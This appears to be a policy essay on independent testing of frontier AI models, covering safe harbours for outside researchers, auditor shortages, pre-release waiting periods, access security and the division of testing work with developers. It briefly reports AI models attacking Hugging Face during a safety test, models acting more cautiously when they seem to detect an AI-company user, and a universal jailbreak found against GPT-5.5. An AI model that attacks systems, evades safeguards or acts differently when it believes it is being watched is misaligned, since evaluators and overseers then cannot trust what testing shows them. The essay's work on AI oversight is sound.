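Protection from retaliation is the hardest term to write. A contract can forbid a developer to sue an evaluator over an honest report, and funding from other sources can keep the evaluator in business. But no contract can easily force a company to invite an evaluator back, and the company can always say that its priorities have changed. Longer agreements would help, since an evaluator with three years of guaranteed access has less to fear in the first two. Requiring developers to explain publicly why they ended an arrangement would also help. The EU's power to demand access avoids the problem, but only for evaluators whom the Commission appoints.

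### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Some researchers test the public version of a model through an ordinary account, without an invitation from the developer. They have no obligations to the developer and can publish whatever they like, so in this respect they are the most independent evaluators.

Developers can still stop outside researchers, who need accounts to test their models. A company can close the account of someone who keeps asking for dangerous things, even if that person is checking whether the model refuses. A Stanford HAI brief on safeguarding third-party research reviewed the policies and enforcement of seven large AI companies and described the barriers that outside researchers face. NTIA reported in 2024 that researchers could also face legal claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or getting around a company's technical controls.

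The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise that people who follow certain rules won't be penalised for their research. The legal part commits the company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report weaknesses responsibly, and the technical part protects their accounts. Both are necessary, because researchers who are safe from lawsuits still can't finish a study if they lose their accounts.

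Computer security offers a partial precedent. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue them. For AI, several of NTIA's commenters wanted a safe harbour from liability for research into AI risks.

A criminal could claim this protection by posing as a researcher. Someone seeking instructions for a nerve agent may type the same words as someone testing whether the model provides them. A company could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people in advance, and protect research on the most dangerous subjects only when those people do it. The company shouldn't do the vouching itself, because researchers would then still need its invitation.

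A safe harbour would also leave the largest gap, which is uninvited researchers' lack of access to internal models. It protects researchers who study models already on sale, through the same black-box access as any customer. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so legal protection would not have let an uninvited researcher examine them.

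## What is lost in skill, speed and security when testing leaves the developer

Better access helps only if enough outsiders know how to use it, and developers argue that their own staff know their systems best. Moving a test outside the company can also delay a release and expose secrets. Money and practice would reduce some of these problems, but not all.

### Too few people for thorough audits

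Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to Fortune (2026). The best-known outside evaluators are small and already busy. METR lists 25 technical staff, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of its employees are now working in Anthropic's offices. If all six are technical staff, about a quarter of METR's experts are working with one developer. Apollo Research had 15 to 20 employees in January and is placing six inside OpenAI.

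AISI is much larger, with a budget of roughly $80 million a year. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028, and developers will have to publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits will add to the demand for auditors. If the law covered eight companies and each audit took 28 person-weeks, as METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic did, five full-time auditors working 45 weeks a year could do them all.

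But that assessment covered only how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is also limited to one subject and will take about 100 person-weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk, so an audit that spent as long on each would take 400 person-weeks. Eight such audits would need about 71 people, slightly more than METR and Apollo employed together on the highest January estimates. The federal bill calls for two audits a year, which would double the number. So the field can probably meet the Illinois requirement in 2028, but mostly with thin audits.

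Headcounts also don't show gaps in expertise. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. That is about right for an audit of a whole company, but it seems too strict for a narrow test. SecureBio, for example, can check what a model knows about biology without employing anyone who manages data centres.

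Fortune expects compulsory verification to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to the field. This is plausible, because a firm can hire and train people once the law guarantees demand for its services. At first, though, many recruits will come from developers' safety teams and public institutes, and moving a good tester from AISI to an audit firm doesn't add to the supply of testers. Public bodies already draw on the same small group. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

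Testing has become expensive in other ways too. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of API credits, The Next Web (2026) reports. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Without free credits, an evaluator would have needed a large grant for a single investigation.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, gives another example in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Clients asked his company for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The test might not last long, because a responsible evaluator would want to report the flaws to the software's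 makers, who would then fix them.

### Weak tests limit insiders too

Developers' greater skill matters less when nobody has a good test. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that there are many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

Models are outgrowing the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace they would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. To measure how long such tasks take a human, an evaluator would have to pay a skilled person for about seven weeks for each task in the test. A developer can afford this more easily than METR can, but each task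 would still take the person just as long.

Models may also have seen the test questions in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* checked 35 groups of tasks in an earlier METR benchmark. Eleven had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks but no public solutions. A model trained on these could do well partly from memory. Private questions help, but evaluators have to keep replacing them.

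A model can also behave differently depending on who appears to be using it. In August Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing what they were told about the user. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. If this result holds up, a developer's own testers could get a slightly more favourable impression of the model than the public would, so they may need someone else to test it even if they know it better than anyone.

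### What a waiting period costs and buys

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than three months later. AISI's full testing process can take well over a month, which would be more than a third of that gap. But the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). In July some testers told Axios they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get.

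A developer can let testers run more tasks per day instead of giving them more days. Axios also reports that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, testers need to run 3,000 tasks without a failure. That would take 15 days at 200 tasks a day, but two days if the developer raised the cap to 1,500. Raising the cap uses some of the developer's computing power but doesn't delay the release.

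The loss from a fixed waiting period, such as the 30 days that the voluntary American scheme allows, is smaller than it first appears. The wait delays each model by a month, but it needn't make releases less frequent, because the company can train the next model in the meantime. The public would use models a month behind the newest, which would manage tasks about 17% shorter if progress continues at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues measured.

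That is still a loss to anyone who could have used the better model. A company also loses sales if its rivals don't wait, which is a good reason to apply the rule to every company. A rule that delayed every update would also delay repairs to safeguards, so it should exempt urgent fixes.

A waiting period can give evaluators time to test the version that customers will get. Transformer reported that AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and AISI couldn't properly test the result. A few days of testing after that change would have been more useful than another month before it. The waiting period should therefore start when the developer hands over the final version, and a major change should restart it, perhaps for a shorter time.

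Delaying a model's public release doesn't prevent harm while the model is still inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, and he is among the evaluators who want outside testing to begin during training. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a safety test, so a rule about public release wouldn't have stopped them.

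Earlier testing would also remove much of the delay, since outsiders could learn how the model works while the company was still building it. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates. Some delay is unavoidable, though, because outsiders can't test the final version until it exists, and the developer has to stop changing it for at least a few days.

### What outside access exposes

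Outside testing gives attackers more targets. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a large amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. The March theft would have been much more serious if the key had been for an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

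The risk depends heavily on what the evaluator can do with the model. Hurel and colleagues rate it by type of access in a matrix. "High" means the access is a main route for an attack that would be much harder without it, "medium" means it clearly helps, and "low" means it helps only slightly or indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating.

| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Copying how it was made | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Access that outlasts the test |
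|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Its internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Its internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings, such as hidden instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
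| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| The computers that run it | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. It is also the only kind they rate as high risk for helping someone use the model to cause real-world harm. They rank access to the model's answers and test results as the least risky overall.

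The risk of someone bypassing safeguards through the model's answers is rated high, but any customer can already question a released model. An evaluator adds much to that risk only if it has access to an unreleased version or one without filters.

The ratings don't show how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. One of their real examples is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most outside tests don't require a developer to let copies of its model leave its control, as Meta did.

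The best protection for weights is therefore to let evaluators use them only on secure machines that block exports. METR's staff at Anthropic work on company equipment, which makes this easier. Hurel and colleagues also recommend physical security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access. To protect hazardous information, they suggest vetting evaluators, restricting access according to each person's clearance, and storing transcripts securely. An evaluator who discovered a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours.

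Their list of controls has no separate entry for tampering, a main danger of the riskiest kind of access, but it does include retraining a model only in an isolated environment. If evaluators worked on a separate copy that the developer later deleted, their changes could not reach customers.

Better technology can make these controls cheaper, but some of them conflict with independence. Hurel and colleagues want someone to log and review evaluators' sessions, which could show the developer what the test contains. The European Commission can have logging switched off during its own evaluations for this reason. A contract that makes evaluators destroy their data protects secrets but stops anyone from rechecking the report. Limiting access to a defined task makes it harder to follow up a surprising result. A neutral custodian could keep the logs and a sealed copy of the data and open them only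 after a suspected leak or a dispute, though the developer would have to trust the custodian too.

### Countries that can't test without help

Most countries have a more basic problem than security. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and the role of ten public institutes in three international tests. It distinguishes deciding what a test measures from controlling the computers, money and model access the test needs.

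Kenya's institute helped write tests but had little role in running them. For a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, it wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. The published records don't show Kenya running any models in any of the three joint exercises. They don't show Canada running any either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries ran tests. The records also don't show whether either institute wanted a larger role. Australia ran its own tests in two of the exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in one.

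This division of work can make the results worse. In the test of agents, automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes that led the exercise. Adan and colleagues can't show that this arrangement caused the errors.

Only two of the twelve African projects achieved what the researchers call high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. The South African team behind SAfriSenti used its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Both teams led the design and controlled their own resources. Another project, IrokoBench, had to combine support from five short-term sources. Adan and colleagues admit that their definition of independence partly builds in the link between independence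 and resources. Twelve projects is also a small sample.

Computing power for studies like these is cheap enough for a government or foundation to provide, but access to unreleased models is harder to get. None of the African benchmarking projects documented such access, so their findings came too late to affect a release. A Kenyan regulator worried about mobile-money fraud could buy all the processors it needed and still have to wait until a model was on sale to test it. Adan and colleagues want institutes in joint tests to have direct access to models, lead at least one part of the work, and receive funding for several years.

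### Sharing the work with developers

Developers can run the frequent tests, which need speed and detailed knowledge, while outsiders set the criteria, repeat a sample of the tests and investigate when something goes wrong.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar split, based on how quickly things change. No evaluator could spend 100 person-weeks every time a developer changed a setting, so automated monitoring would follow a model's behaviour from day to day. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would occasionally examine slower-moving matters such as a company's safety culture.

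Writing the tests is a good use of scarce experts because several developers can use the same test. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, describes METR's aim of building test procedures that a government, a developer's own team or another outsider could run. A developer could still run a good procedure badly, or report only its best attempt, so outsiders would need to repeat some of the tests.

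Repeating a random sample of a developer's tests is more likely to catch frequent misreporting than a single false result. If a developer ran 200 tests in a year and misreported ten, outsiders who repeated a random 20 would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of those ten. If it misreported only one, the chance would be 10%. Outsiders should therefore always repeat the few tests on which a release depends, and choose the rest at random.

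Reviewing documents requires even fewer resources. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Such a review works well as a first stage, but reviewers who rely on the developer's evidence can't find what the developer missed or left out.

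Independence matters most when investigating incidents, because the people who built the system may have caused the failure. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but doesn't certify aircraft. It lets manufacturers supply engineers and technical facts but decides the probable cause itself. An AI investigator could use a developer's engineers in the same way if it had a legal right to the records and money for its own computing.

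Under any of these arrangements, the developer would usually see a bad result first and could quietly repeat the test until the model passed. To prevent this, the developer's systems could send an outside body a record of every test as it started. That body would then draw its sample from the full list, including the tests with bad results.
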